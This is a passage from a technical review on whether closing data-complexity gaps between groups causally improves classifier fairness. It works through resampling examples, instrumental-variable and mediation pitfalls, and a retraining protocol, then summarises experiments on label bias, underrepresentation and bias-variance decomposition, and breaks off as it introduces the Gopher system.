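Setting total cholesterol to medium is an ambiguous manipulation because it could mean either of the two middle rows. In the invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease 48%. A drug that brings total cholesterol to medium could lower a patient's risk to 10% or raise it to 80%.

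A rule miner would find none of this. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease, so the rule "medium → heart disease" has a lift of 1.26. Budhathoki and colleagues' policy of mixing the possible manipulations in their natural proportions also gives 61%, but no patient who takes a single drug gets that mixture of manipulations.

A randomised trial would not reveal the problem either. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a trial of one drug would produce one number, and nothing would show that reaching the same cholesterol level another way would have produced a different one. Randomisation deals with confounders, but it can't make an ambiguous treatment precise. An experiment has the same problem if it closes a complexity gap in one way and reports the result as the effect of closing the gap.

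Changing a summary doesn't always have an ambiguous effect. In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and every way of reaching a medium level gives a 30% risk. The effect on heart disease then doesn't depend on how the total is changed, but the effect on another disease, which only HDL causes, still does. A complexity gap might likewise have a determinate effect on one fairness metric and an ambiguous effect on another.

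### Closing a C2 gap in three ways

Suppose a lender's dataset has 1,000 people in each group, and 500 people in the privileged group and 200 in the unprivileged group repaid their loans. The base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Lorena and colleagues' formula gives C2 values of 0 and 0.53, a gap of 0.53. A perfectly accurate classifier approves exactly the people who repaid, so its statistical parity difference is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30.

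An engineer can change a group's base rate by deleting or duplicating the group's records of one class (resampling). The table shows three ways to close the gap and the result of each for a classifier that remains perfectly accurate on the edited data.

| Group resampled | Base rate, privileged | Base rate, unprivileged | C2 gap | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | −0.30 |
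| Unprivileged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Privileged | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.30 |

Each edit closes the gap in C2, because C2 is the same for base rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and for 0.65 and 0.35. But one edit removes the disparity, another doubles it and the third leaves it unchanged. If the engineer keeps the groups the same size, all three edits also bring the overall share of favourable labels to 50%, so the engineer couldn't tell them apart by checking the balance of the whole dataset.

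According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about what an intervention would do is most naturally read as true only if it holds for every way of carrying it out. By that standard, "closing the C2 gap would make the classifier fair" is false here, even though one way of closing the gap does make it fair.

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves when changing an average has a single well-defined effect, assuming each component affects the outcome linearly. If the components can change in any combination, the effect is well defined only when every component has the same effect on the outcome. If they can only shift together by the same amount, it is always well defined. The two base rates have opposite effects on the parity difference, so raising the average base rate from 0.35 to 0.5 has no single result. If both rates must shift by the same amount, the parity difference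 stays the same.

Other work treats the problem as one of choosing better variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) shows that averages can have a valid causal interpretation under certain conditions, while *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) questions whether everyday causal talk about such summaries often meets conditions like these. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) proposes grouping detailed states by their effects and making each group one value of the summary variable. For a perfectly accurate classifier, the signed difference between base rates meets this standard for statistical parity, because every dataset with the same difference gives the same result. The C2 gap does not meet it, because datasets with the same gap can give different results.

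N1 can be ambiguous too, because it can fall by the same amount whether an edit corrects a label or adds an error. In the earlier example, the four poorest of six borrowers defaulted and the two richest repaid. A clerk wrongly recorded the third poorest as having repaid, which raised N1 from 2/6 to 4/6. Changing one label can bring N1 back to 2/6, either by correcting the clerk's error or by wrongly recording that the fourth poorest also repaid. A classifier trained on the corrected data would approve only the two richest borrowers, while one trained on the data with both errors would also approve two borrowers who defaulted.

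### Editing the training data without editing the test

The parity differences in the C2 table describe a classifier tested on edited data. Suppose the engineer resamples only the training data and the classifier stays accurate on the original test data. It still approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so the parity difference remains −0.30 after all three edits. Resampling has removed the gap in the training data without changing the decision any applicant receives.

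Suárez Ferreira and colleagues tested each classifier by cross-validation within a single dataset, so anyone who edited a dataset and re-ran that procedure unchanged would also be editing the test data. The disparity could then seem to disappear only because the edit had removed the people who revealed it from the test data.

Real classifiers make mistakes, and resampling their training data can change their decisions. Suppose the lender's classifier uses only each applicant's group and credit grade, and approves a grade if more than half of the people with it repaid. The table shows the unprivileged group before and after the engineer randomly deletes 600 of its 800 defaulters from the training data.

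| Grade | People | Repaid | Share repaid, original | Share repaid, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 90% | 97% |
| B | 300 | 90 | 30% | 63% |
| C | 600 | 20 | 3% | 12% |

Before the edit, the classifier approves only grade A, or 10% of the group. Afterwards it also approves grade B, which raises the approval rate to 40% when the test data have the original mix of people. If it approves half of the privileged group both before and after the edit, the parity difference goes from −0.40 to −0.10, just inside the range that the study counted as fair. Of the 300 people it newly approves, 210 would default.

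The deletion multiplies everyone's odds of having repaid by four. A repayment probability above 50% in the edited data therefore corresponds to odds above one to four, or a probability above 20%, in the original data. The lender could have made identical decisions by lowering the group's approval threshold to 20% without editing the data. The C2 gap in the training data would then still be 0.53. So even when an edit closes the gap and improves fairness on untouched test data, the improvement may come from a simpler change, such as a lower effective threshold. The researcher could check this by making the simpler change separately.

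### Why the bias setting is a poor instrument

The artificial datasets seem to offer a way to avoid these edits. Researchers who can't experiment on a suspected cause sometimes use an instrument, which is a variable that influences the suspected cause and is connected to the outcome in no other way. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known study that used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages. The strength of a bias mechanism looks like a promising instrument for complexity, because the researchers chose it and it changes the gap.

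An instrument must meet three conditions. It must be associated with the suspected cause (relevance), which holds for most of the mechanisms but not for measurement bias on R. It must share no common cause with the outcome (exchangeability), which holds by design in the simulation. And it must affect the outcome only through the suspected cause (the exclusion restriction). The bias setting fails this third condition because recording good borrowers as defaulters teaches a classifier to refuse similar people, whatever the effect on N1.

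The size of the resulting error is easy to work out if the effects are linear. Suppose strengthening the mechanism by one step raises the gap by δ, each unit of gap changes the fairness metric by β, and the mechanism changes the metric by a further d through other routes. The standard estimate divides the mechanism's effect on the outcome by its effect on the suspected cause:

(βδ + d) / δ = β + d/δ.

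For example, suppose more labelling errors raise the N1 gap by 0.1 and change the parity difference by −0.30. The estimate is −3 per unit of gap, so an analyst would expect closing a gap of 0.1 to recover 0.30. If −0.28 of the change came directly from the labels, the true effect would be −0.2 per unit, and closing the gap would recover only 0.02. The error is largest for mechanisms that hardly change the gap, because the estimate divides by δ.

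Different mechanisms would also give conflicting estimates. With plain undersampling, large gaps would appear to hardly matter, while with labelling bias, moderate gaps would appear to matter a good deal. If each metric has one fixed effect, the exclusion restriction can't hold for both mechanisms.

However, a metric may not have one fixed effect, which makes even an instrument that looks valid hard to interpret. Tsao and colleagues show this for treatments that are sums of several unmeasured components. Suppose an N1 gap is the sum of a part due to wrong labels, which changes the parity difference by −1 per unit, and a part due to real overlap between the classes, which has no effect. A mechanism that raises the first part by 0.15 and the second by 0.05 gives an estimate of −0.15/0.20 = −0.75. Reducing only the overlap would not change the parity difference, and correcting only the labels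 would improve it by more than the estimate predicts.

The estimate is right if all the components have the same effect per unit, or if the engineer changes them in the same proportions as the mechanism did. Tsao and colleagues consider the first condition close to trivial and the second highly contrived. An engineer would rarely know those proportions.

### What a mediation analysis would have to assume

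A mediation analysis tries to split the mechanism's effect into a part that passes through the gap and a part that doesn't. In a linear model, one step of the mechanism changes the gap by a, each unit of gap changes fairness by b, and the mechanism changes fairness by c through all other routes. The total effect is c + ab, of which ab is mediated. Unlike the instrument approach, this allows for other routes, but it requires several assumptions:

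- No unrecorded variable affects both the mechanism and either the gap or fairness. The researchers set the mechanism, so this holds in the simulation.
- No unrecorded variable affects both the gap and fairness among datasets with the same mechanism at the same strength.
- The mechanism does not itself affect any of the variables that confound the gap and fairness.
- The gap varies among datasets with the same mechanism and strength, so that there is something to compare.
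- A change in the gap has the same effect however it comes about.

The 73 datasets fail the fourth assumption, and generating more at each setting would put the confounding assumptions at risk.

An experiment that changes complexity must hold group size fixed. At any given rate of undersampling, datasets with fewer members of the undersampled group will tend to have larger gaps in some complexity metrics, and their classifiers will tend to make more errors on that group. An analyst who ignores group size may therefore attribute part of the harm from undersampling to the complexity gap, even if the gap has no effect on errors.

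Adjusting for group size removes this false association. It also blocks one of the main routes by which undersampling affects fairness, so the coefficient c no longer measures all of the effect that bypasses the gap. Under the back-door criterion, a graphical test that Budhathoki and colleagues use, an analyst can make this adjustment to estimate the gap's own effect, because the gap does not affect group size, but not to estimate the total effect of undersampling, because undersampling does affect group size. Estimating both effects therefore takes two separate calculations, and the graph has to be right for each.

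The split would mean little for C2 and statistical parity even with perfect data, because both mostly reflect the base rates when the classifier is accurate.

### A protocol for closing a gap and retraining

An experiment with the right comparisons can avoid most of these assumptions. The steps below use the lender's dataset, with the unprivileged group's 200 repayers and 800 defaulters as training records.

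1. Name the suspected source and the exact edit. "Delete 600 of the unprivileged group's 800 defaulters at random" is precise enough to repeat, whereas "reduce the imbalance" could describe any row of the C2 table. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues suggest "undersampling of the majority subgroup", among other remedies. If that means removing people at random from the larger group, it leaves both base rates, and therefore the C2 gap, about where they were.

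2. Set the test data aside before editing anything, and use the same people to test every version. Where an audit has corrected their labels, report the results on the corrected labels as well. Statistical parity doesn't use labels, but the other two metrics do. Suppose the classifier approves 50 people, and the original labels wrongly list 10 of them as defaulters. Its false discovery rate is 20% by those labels and zero by the corrected ones, so a successful repair can look like a failure.

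3. Choose the fairness metric, the classifier and the smallest improvement worth having in advance. Three metrics and three classifiers give nine results. If an edit did nothing and each result independently had a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there would be a 37% chance of at least one false success.

4. Close the same gap in several ways. The engineer could delete 600 of the unprivileged group's defaulters, duplicate its repayers until there are 800, or delete 375 of the privileged group's 500 defaulters. The last of these raises the privileged base rate to 0.8, so it should help if the gap is what matters and may well do harm if the base rates are. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) handles a similar choice by sampling at random from the detailed changes that fit one high-level setting. A researcher can do the same with the records she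 deletes, but she should still include the edits that an engineer would actually make.

5. Pair each edit with a control edit of the same size that leaves the gap alone. Deleting 600 of the group's records regardless of class leaves about 80 repayers and 320 defaulters. The group is then as small as after the real edit, but its base rate is still 20%, so a difference between the two results can't be due to group size.

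6. Vary the dose, and record the gap as a number. The table below shows that the C2 gap falls slowly at first.

7. Repeat everything with different random seeds, which determine the records deleted and any random choices in training. Suppose the improvement typically varies by 0.03 (its standard deviation) from one seed to the next. A single run could easily be wrong by 0.06, while the average of 20 runs would usually be within about 0.014. More seeds cannot show whether the result applies to other datasets, so the experiment also needs several of those.

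| Defaulters deleted | Unprivileged base rate | C2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.53 |
| 150 | 24% | 0.44 |
| 300 | 29% | 0.31 |
| 450 | 36% | 0.14 |
| 600 | 50% | 0 |

After 490 deletions, the gap would be 0.09, below the study's cut-off of 0.1, but the base rates would still differ by 11 percentage points. A researcher who recorded only whether the gap reached the cut-off would count it as removed.

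The experimenter should also compute the other complexity metrics after every edit, because few edits change only one. Duplicating a record gives it an identical neighbour with the same label. This lowers N3, the error rate of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest case, without making new applicants easier to classify. A control edit that swaps labels within a group would suit an experiment on C2 because it keeps the group's base rate constant, but it would probably raise N1.

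Three edits and three controls, each at four doses with 20 seeds, require 480 training runs per classifier, plus 20 on the unedited data. Training the simple classifiers in the study takes little computation, but recomputing N1 takes more.

### What each result would support

The results should be read on the fixed test data, against both the unedited version and the control edits.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
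|---|---|
| Every edit that closes the gap improves the metric by a similar amount, and the controls do not | The gap, or something else that all these edits change, affects this metric for this classifier |
| Some edits that close the gap help, while others do nothing or do harm | Closing the gap is not what helps, and any claim should name the edit that worked |
| A control edit helps as much as the edit it matches | The gap is probably not responsible, and the number of records may be |
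| The edits close the gap but the metric hardly changes | The gap is not keeping this classifier unfair, although the bias mechanism may be |
| Correcting the suspected source helps while the gap stays the same | The source affects fairness by another route |
| The metric improves only when the test data are edited too | There is no evidence that anyone would receive a different decision |

The fourth result requires precise estimates. If the uncertainty around "no change" includes improvements large enough to matter, the experiment is inconclusive. A steady improvement as the dose increases strengthens the first result, but the control edits are still needed to distinguish the effect of the gap from the effect of anything else that grows with the edit.

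Even the first result covers only the edits the researcher tried. In the C2 example, someone who tested only deletion and duplication in the unprivileged group would find that both help, and might attribute the improvement to the gap. Resampling the privileged group would reveal the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general remedy for unclear causes, which is replacing them with ones people can straightforwardly manipulate. Here, the causal claim would be about the number of defaulters from one group in the training data.

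All of these results concern whether a repair helps. They don't show that the thing repaired caused the original unfairness, because a repair can compensate for a fault without removing it.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in the unprivileged group repaid, but one branch recorded 200 of them as defaulters, so the recorded base rate is 20%. The classifier learns the branch's pattern and approves only the other 200, along with the 500 repayers in the privileged group, which gives a parity difference of −0.30. Correcting the labels raises the base rate to 40%, and a classifier that learns the corrected pattern perfectly has a parity difference of −0.10.

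Suppose an engineer leaves the labels unchanged but duplicates favourable records from other branches until the classifier approves 300 more people there, none of whom would repay. The approval rates are then equal.

| Repair | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Correct the branch's labels | −0.10 | 0 |
| Duplicate records from other branches | 0 | −0.50 |

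Duplication is the better repair when judged by statistical parity, but the 200 borrowers whose records the branch got wrong still get no loans. A shortage of favourable records from other branches did not cause the disparity.

To show that the labelling errors caused the disparity, an investigator would need evidence that the errors occurred in this dataset, such as the branch's payment records. She would also need to show that correcting only these errors reduces the disparity. It would also help to show that adding the same errors to clean data produces the disparity, and that the people whose decisions change are the ones whose labels were wrong. In this example, the errors account for 0.20 of the 0.30 difference in approval rates. The remaining 0.10 reflects a real difference in repayment, whose causes are not in the lender's records.

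## What experiments on training data have found

Researchers have run many remove-and-retrain experiments on fairness, but few include control edits. Most of the experiments change a source of unfairness, such as the accuracy of one group's labels, so they support claims about that source. None closed a gap in C2, N1, L3 or density and then retrained the model, which would test the mined rules directly. Two experiments changed the difficulty of the training data, and both found little effect on fairness.

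### Missing records, wrong labels and proxies

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared three common flaws by adding them to seven datasets. They left the test data unchanged.

- For underrepresentation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the unprivileged group's training records.
- For label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable training labels to unfavourable.
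- For proxies, which are features that reveal group membership, they trained a second classifier to predict each person's group from the other features. They then weakened the proxies by repeatedly removing the feature most correlated with the group.

They measured proxy strength by the second classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group and a random member of the other in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

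The table shows the average equal opportunity difference over ten runs for logistic regression on the five tabular datasets and neural networks on the two collections of medical images. Ceccon and colleagues subtract the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's, so here a positive value means the unprivileged group does worse. For the images, a diagnosis counts as favourable because it leads to treatment.

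| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | No added flaw | 80% of group deleted | Whole group deleted | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (crime rates of communities), race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
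| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (credit), age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Deleting 80% of the unprivileged group hardly changed the results, partly because some of the datasets are large. In Adult, more than 2,000 women remained in the training data. German has only 1,000 records, but its results varied so much between runs that a change of less than about 0.1 would not have been significant.

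Deleting the whole group sometimes had a large effect, especially on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their equal opportunity difference rose from 0.10 to 0.30 for gender in Adult, but fell from 0.31 to 0.16 for marital status. The finding that underrepresentation matters little therefore applies only when some of the group remains in the data.

Label bias did more damage, since changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels in Adult raised the difference as much as deleting every woman. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity for classifiers of face images. Raising the amount of label bias from 0.2 to 0.4 increased a standard classifier's gap in error rates between groups from 0.088 to 0.291. Four other training methods had gaps between 0.286 and 0.303 at the higher level, so they did little to compensate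 for the wrong labels.

But label bias had no significant effect on COMPAS or Folktables, even when every favourable label in the unprivileged group was changed to unfavourable. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this to weak proxies, and a simple calculation shows why proxies should matter. Suppose people with certain features have a probability p of a favourable true label, whichever group they belong to, and a share f of the unprivileged group's favourable labels are changed to unfavourable. A classifier predicts a favourable label when it estimates the probability of one to be above one half.

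If the features reveal the group, a member has a favourable label with probability p(1 − f). The classifier therefore gives that member a favourable prediction only if p is above 0.5/(1 − f). This threshold is 62.5% when f = 0.2, and it reaches 100% when f = 0.5, so no member can exceed it from that point on.

If a person's group can't be predicted from the features, the classifier has to treat both groups alike. The threshold for everyone is then 0.5/(1 − qf), where q is the unprivileged group's share of the people with those features. In COMPAS q is about 40%, so changing all of the group's favourable labels (f = 1) would raise the threshold to 83%.

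Label bias can thus deprive many people of favourable decisions without widening the gap between groups. Ceccon and colleagues found that the privileged group's rate also fell in COMPAS, Folktables and German. But on the chest X-rays, the proxies are nearly perfect. The difference of 0.48 there is about as large as it could be, because the network detected only 46% of the men's conditions with the original labels.

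Comparing datasets doesn't establish that proxies worsen the effects of label bias, since the datasets also differ in size and in the share of people from each group. The feature-removal experiment is better evidence. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, shows that proxy strength in Adult fell from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.56 with five, and that label bias had much less effect on the equal opportunity difference with five. But the removed features may also have helped to predict income. A control that removed features unrelated to gender but equally useful for predicting income would show whether the loss of proxies was responsible.

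Ceccon and colleagues also combined the flaws. With 20% of the labels wrong, six of the eight rows showed a smaller difference when the unprivileged group was left out of the training data than when it was included. Leaving the group out also removes all of its wrong labels, which makes this result less surprising. The evidence is fairly weak, because marital status is the only row where the improvement (0.13) exceeded the standard deviation across runs, and in that row leaving the group out also helped when the labels were correct.

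### Detecting the flaws without clean data

An engineer usually has no clean test set, so Ceccon and colleagues proposed measuring each flaw from the dataset itself. For underrepresentation they subtract one group's share of the records from the other's, and for proxies they use the AUC of the classifier that predicts the group. Their measure of label bias, the separation difference, is the average of two comparisons:

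- how often a classifier ranks a favourable case from the privileged group above an unfavourable case from the unprivileged group, minus the same rate with the groups swapped;
- how often it ranks a favourable case above an unfavourable one within the privileged group, minus the same rate within the unprivileged group.

The within-group comparison closely resembles a complexity gap. It measures how much easier the classes are to separate in one group than in the other. Unlike the gaps in the mined rules, it is signed, so it also shows which group is easier. As the researchers changed more labels, this separation difference rose in every dataset, though only barely in COMPAS. Wrong labels can therefore produce a gap in difficulty between groups.

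The reverse inference is less secure because, as Ceccon and colleagues accept, it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted labels from accurate data in which the groups really differ. They also tested whether their measures could predict when removing the single strongest proxy would reduce unfairness. Adult, with marital status as the attribute, has strong proxies and a large separation difference, while Folktables has neither. As predicted, removing the proxy greatly reduced unfairness in Adult and made almost no difference in Folktables, but two datasets are a small test.

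### Changing a group's share of the data

Deleting a group's records reduces both its share and the total amount of data. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%. On the Adult dataset, they trained classifiers made of many small decision trees at 21 shares. The classifiers were less accurate for some groups defined by race, age and gender than for others, and changing the shares had little effect on these differences except near 0 and 100%.

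They also studied the records of 48,612 intensive care patients. When they sampled patients at random within each group, some mix of ages made the classifier equally accurate for both age groups, but no mix of ethnicities or genders made it equally accurate for those groups. They then changed the mix by choosing which hospitals supplied the records. For ethnicity and gender, raising a group's share of the training data above its share of the test data now made predictions worse for everyone. This is a real example of an ambiguous edit, because choosing hospitals changes much more than the mix of patients.

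Borza and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why shares matter so little. For a classifier that uses one numerical feature, they derive the expected difference in error between two groups as

√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how noisy each group's labels are. The difference is zero when n₀ = (σ₀/σ₁)² × n₁. A group whose labels are three times as noisy therefore needs nine times as many records, which an equal share of the data would not provide. Both terms shrink to zero as the data grow, so the formula describes only the errors that come from having too few records. A group whose outcomes are inherently harder to predict could still have more errors with unlimited data.

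Using simulated people, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also found that dropping records at random (random undersampling) had no effect on the fairness metrics except in extreme cases. When mitigation methods changed the results, they improved some group fairness metrics and worsened others.

*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits that seems to show the opposite. Most images of each digit shared one colour, and rebalancing the colours helped more when that majority was larger. The colour predicted the label, so a classifier could learn to use colour instead of shape. Ceccon and colleagues deleted records regardless of their labels, which gives a classifier no such shortcut. The difference suggests that a group's share of the records with each label matters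 more than its share of the whole dataset, although digits of an unusual colour are a poor substitute for groups of people.

### Splitting an error gap into bias, variance and noise

These experiments show which flaws matter on average, but an engineer also needs to know why a particular classifier makes more errors on one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag proposed a way to diagnose this in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). They imagine training the same kind of classifier on many datasets drawn from the same population, and compare its usual prediction for each person with the best prediction possible from the recorded features. They call the difference "bias" in the statistical sense, meaning a systematic error by the model.

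| Part of the error | What it measures | Remedy if the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (B) | How often the usual prediction differs from the best possible one | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance (V) | How often the prediction from one training set differs from the usual prediction | Collect more records |
| Noise (N) | How often even the best possible prediction is wrong | Measure more informative features |

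Each group's expected error rate is the sum of its three parts, so the size of the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The same decomposition works for false positive rates, false negative rates and squared errors. It implies that if the groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their errors unless someone adds information or makes some people's predictions worse than the best possible.

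The parts of the formula are not fully separate, because for ordinary classification errors some of them carry weights. Suppose applicants of a certain type repay 80% of the time, so the best prediction is to approve them and the noise is 0.2. If 30% of training sets produce a classifier that refuses them, the variance is 0.3 and the expected error is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The formula gives the same total because it multiplies the noise by 0.4, which is twice the share of training sets that give the best prediction, minus one, so the sum is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.38. Enough extra records would bring the error down to 0.2, an improvement of 0.18, although an engineer might expect 0.3 from the variance.

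The group differences can also offset one another. If noise causes more errors among men and variance causes more among women, collecting more records may reduce only the women's errors and so widen the gap.

Chen and colleagues tried the diagnosis on the Adult dataset with a random forest. The forest missed 45% of high-income women and 39% of high-income men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between these false negative rates by 40%. They fitted a curve to the error rates at different training set sizes and estimated that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points, roughly the same as with the full dataset.

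The researchers set the sample size themselves, so this shows that sample size affects the false negative gap. The finding that deleting 80% of the women hardly mattered is consistent with this, because that experiment kept all of the men and started from a much larger training set.

The evidence about noise is weaker. One method estimated the men's unavoidable error at no more than 4%, while another estimated it at no less than 10%. The estimates were higher for men than for women, but 31% of men and 11% of women in Adult have high incomes, so even a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would make more errors on men. Chen and colleagues also found that among managers, the classifier missed 41% of high-income women and 16% of high-income men. They suggested that more detailed job categories might help, but didn't collect any.

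More records again seemed to help in two other tasks, predicting deaths in intensive care and ratings in book reviews. Some differences between ethnic groups shrank as the training set of hospital notes grew. For the reviews, the squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap, but this is an extrapolation, because nobody collected them.

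Borza and colleagues later objected that deciding which part dominates requires the best possible classifier, which is often impractical to find. They still tested one of the remedies, which was to make their models more flexible. Using deeper trees and more of them generally reduced the gaps between men and women in Adult, whatever the mix of the training data. Accuracy also tended to improve, although the AUC fell moderately for the most complex models. In this case, part of the disparity came from a model that was too simple and could be reduced without editing the data.

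The decomposition also helps interpret complexity gaps. One of Chen and colleagues' noise estimates uses the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is almost the same as the complexity metric N3. A gap in N3, or in the closely related N1, could reflect noise, where the features don't distinguish the classes well in one group, or sparse data, where each person's nearest neighbour is far away. More records would help only with sparse data, and a rule that links the gap to unfairness doesn't show which problem is present.

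### Changing how difficult the training data are

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, came closest to equalising difficulty across groups. They trained neural networks to outline breast tumours in scans, a task on which such networks often do worse for younger patients. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by how well it overlapped with an expert's. When they trained on 349 patients from each of three age groups, the average scores of the best and worst groups differed by 0.040. The difference was 0.036 after they retrained with the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases in each group.

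The researchers conclude that the number of hard cases doesn't explain the disparity, and that young patients' cases are harder to learn in some other way. Young patients' tumours were 66% larger on average than older patients' and varied more in size. But the edit only roughly equalised difficulty. A case counted as easy if an existing automatic system had outlined the tumour well and hard otherwise, so young patients' hard cases could still be harder than other patients' hard cases. The collection also has only 349 young patients, so the chosen mix of easy and hard cases must be theirs, and the edit changed the training data only for the two older groups.

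Changing the labels had a larger effect. When the researchers trained a network on the automatic system's outlines instead of the experts', the gap widened to 0.066. In a milder version, they replaced the experts' outlines only where the automatic ones were already good. The gap was 0.042 with replacements for young patients and 0.057 with replacements for older ones, and the researchers describe these results as stable. If a change of 0.017 is within the normal variation, the change of 0.004 from balancing difficulty is very little evidence either way.

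The choice of test labels also affected the measured gap. The original network's gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040 when judged against the automatic outlines.

In *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, Cook, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) built two training sets for each of five tasks, one from hard cases and one from randomly chosen cases. In four of the tasks, classifiers predicted from a person's written answers whether they scored above or below the median for anxiety, numeracy, health literacy or trust in doctors. A case was hard if the person's score was close to the median. The fifth task was to detect depression from transcribed interviews, and there the researchers judged difficulty by errors in automatic transcription.

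Cook and colleagues trained 220 classifiers and compared groups by the ratio of their rates of positive predictions. This ratio differed significantly between hard and random training data in only one of 27 comparisons, which was for age in the depression task. They conclude that the choice of complexity metric doesn't affect demographic fairness. But they selected cases by only one metric in each task, so they compared hard cases with random ones, not one metric with another.

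It also provides little evidence about complexity gaps. Selecting hard cases from the whole population can make the data harder for every group without changing the differences between groups. For anxiety, the two training sets didn't differ significantly even on the metric used to select them. Some groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect on them. For example, people over 55 made up about 2% of those who gave written answers.

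### What it means to intervene on a score

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, treating 12 methods for making classifiers fairer as adjustable interventions. Six change the training data, three change how the model learns and three change its predictions. If a method had no setting to adjust, the researchers applied it to a random share of the data, from none to all.

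Researchers trained neural networks on the Adult, COMPAS and German datasets, with two protected attributes for each dataset. For every network, they recorded properties of the dataset and measures of accuracy, fairness and resistance to attacks on the training and test data. The DiBS algorithm then searched for causal graphs that fitted these records, producing six graphs with 46 variables each.

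To estimate the average effect of one variable X on another variable Y, they used double machine learning. One model predicts X from the confounders in the graph, and another predicts Y from the same confounders. Subtracting each prediction from the actual value leaves the part that the confounders don't explain. In the simplest version, the estimated effect is the slope of a line fitted to these remainders:

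effect = Σ (X − predicted X)(Y − predicted Y) / Σ (X − predicted X)².

Ji and colleagues used these estimates to study trade-offs, where a method improves one metric and worsens another. The results depended heavily on the metric. In the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, eight of the 12 methods produced a trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity, but only one produced a trade-off between accuracy and disparate impact. Both fairness metrics compare the same two rates, but statistical parity is their difference and disparate impact is their ratio.

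The graphs also helped them choose combinations of methods. For sex in Adult, their choice reduced the statistical parity difference from 0.173 to about 0.001 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. A competing approach, which can select only one method, reduced the difference to 0.112 and lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage points. Their choices reduced the difference more than the competing approach did in all six settings.

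This is good evidence about the methods, because the researchers set each method's strength and measured the effects. The evidence for the arrows between metrics is weaker. The six graphs had 138 arrows on average, but only 14 arrows appeared in all of them. Two graphs for the same dataset shared 30% to 50% of their arrows. Ji and colleagues attribute the differences to real variation between settings. Six doctoral students who reviewed parts of the graphs rejected only 2% to 10% of the arrows, but it is much easier to accept a plausible arrow than to find the right one independently.

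The most frequent causes of trade-offs in these graphs are metrics computed on the training data. They appear 190 times, compared with 38 for test metrics and 29 for properties of the dataset. Ji and colleagues therefore advise developers to pay closer attention to training metrics. But a network's training and test scores have a common cause, the trained network itself. Computing the training score on a different set of people after training had finished would change that score without changing the network's predictions on the test data.

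Ji and colleagues call such scores "un-interventional" because a user can't set them directly. Their algorithm still calculates what would happen under do(X) when X is one of these scores. Such an intervention is as ambiguous as closing a complexity gap, since an engineer could raise training accuracy by enlarging the network, adding records or weakening a fairness method. The effect of a method's setting on a fairness metric isn't ambiguous in this way, because an engineer can change the setting as the researchers did.

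## Tracing unfairness to describable parts of the training data

*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, a system that uses pattern mining to choose which training records to delete to make a classifier fairer. Each pattern describes part of the training data, such as "women under 45". Gopher scores a pattern by estimating how much deleting the matching records and retraining the classifier would reduce unfairness. Unlike support, confidence and lift, these scores estimate the effect of an intervention.

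### How Gopher scores a pattern

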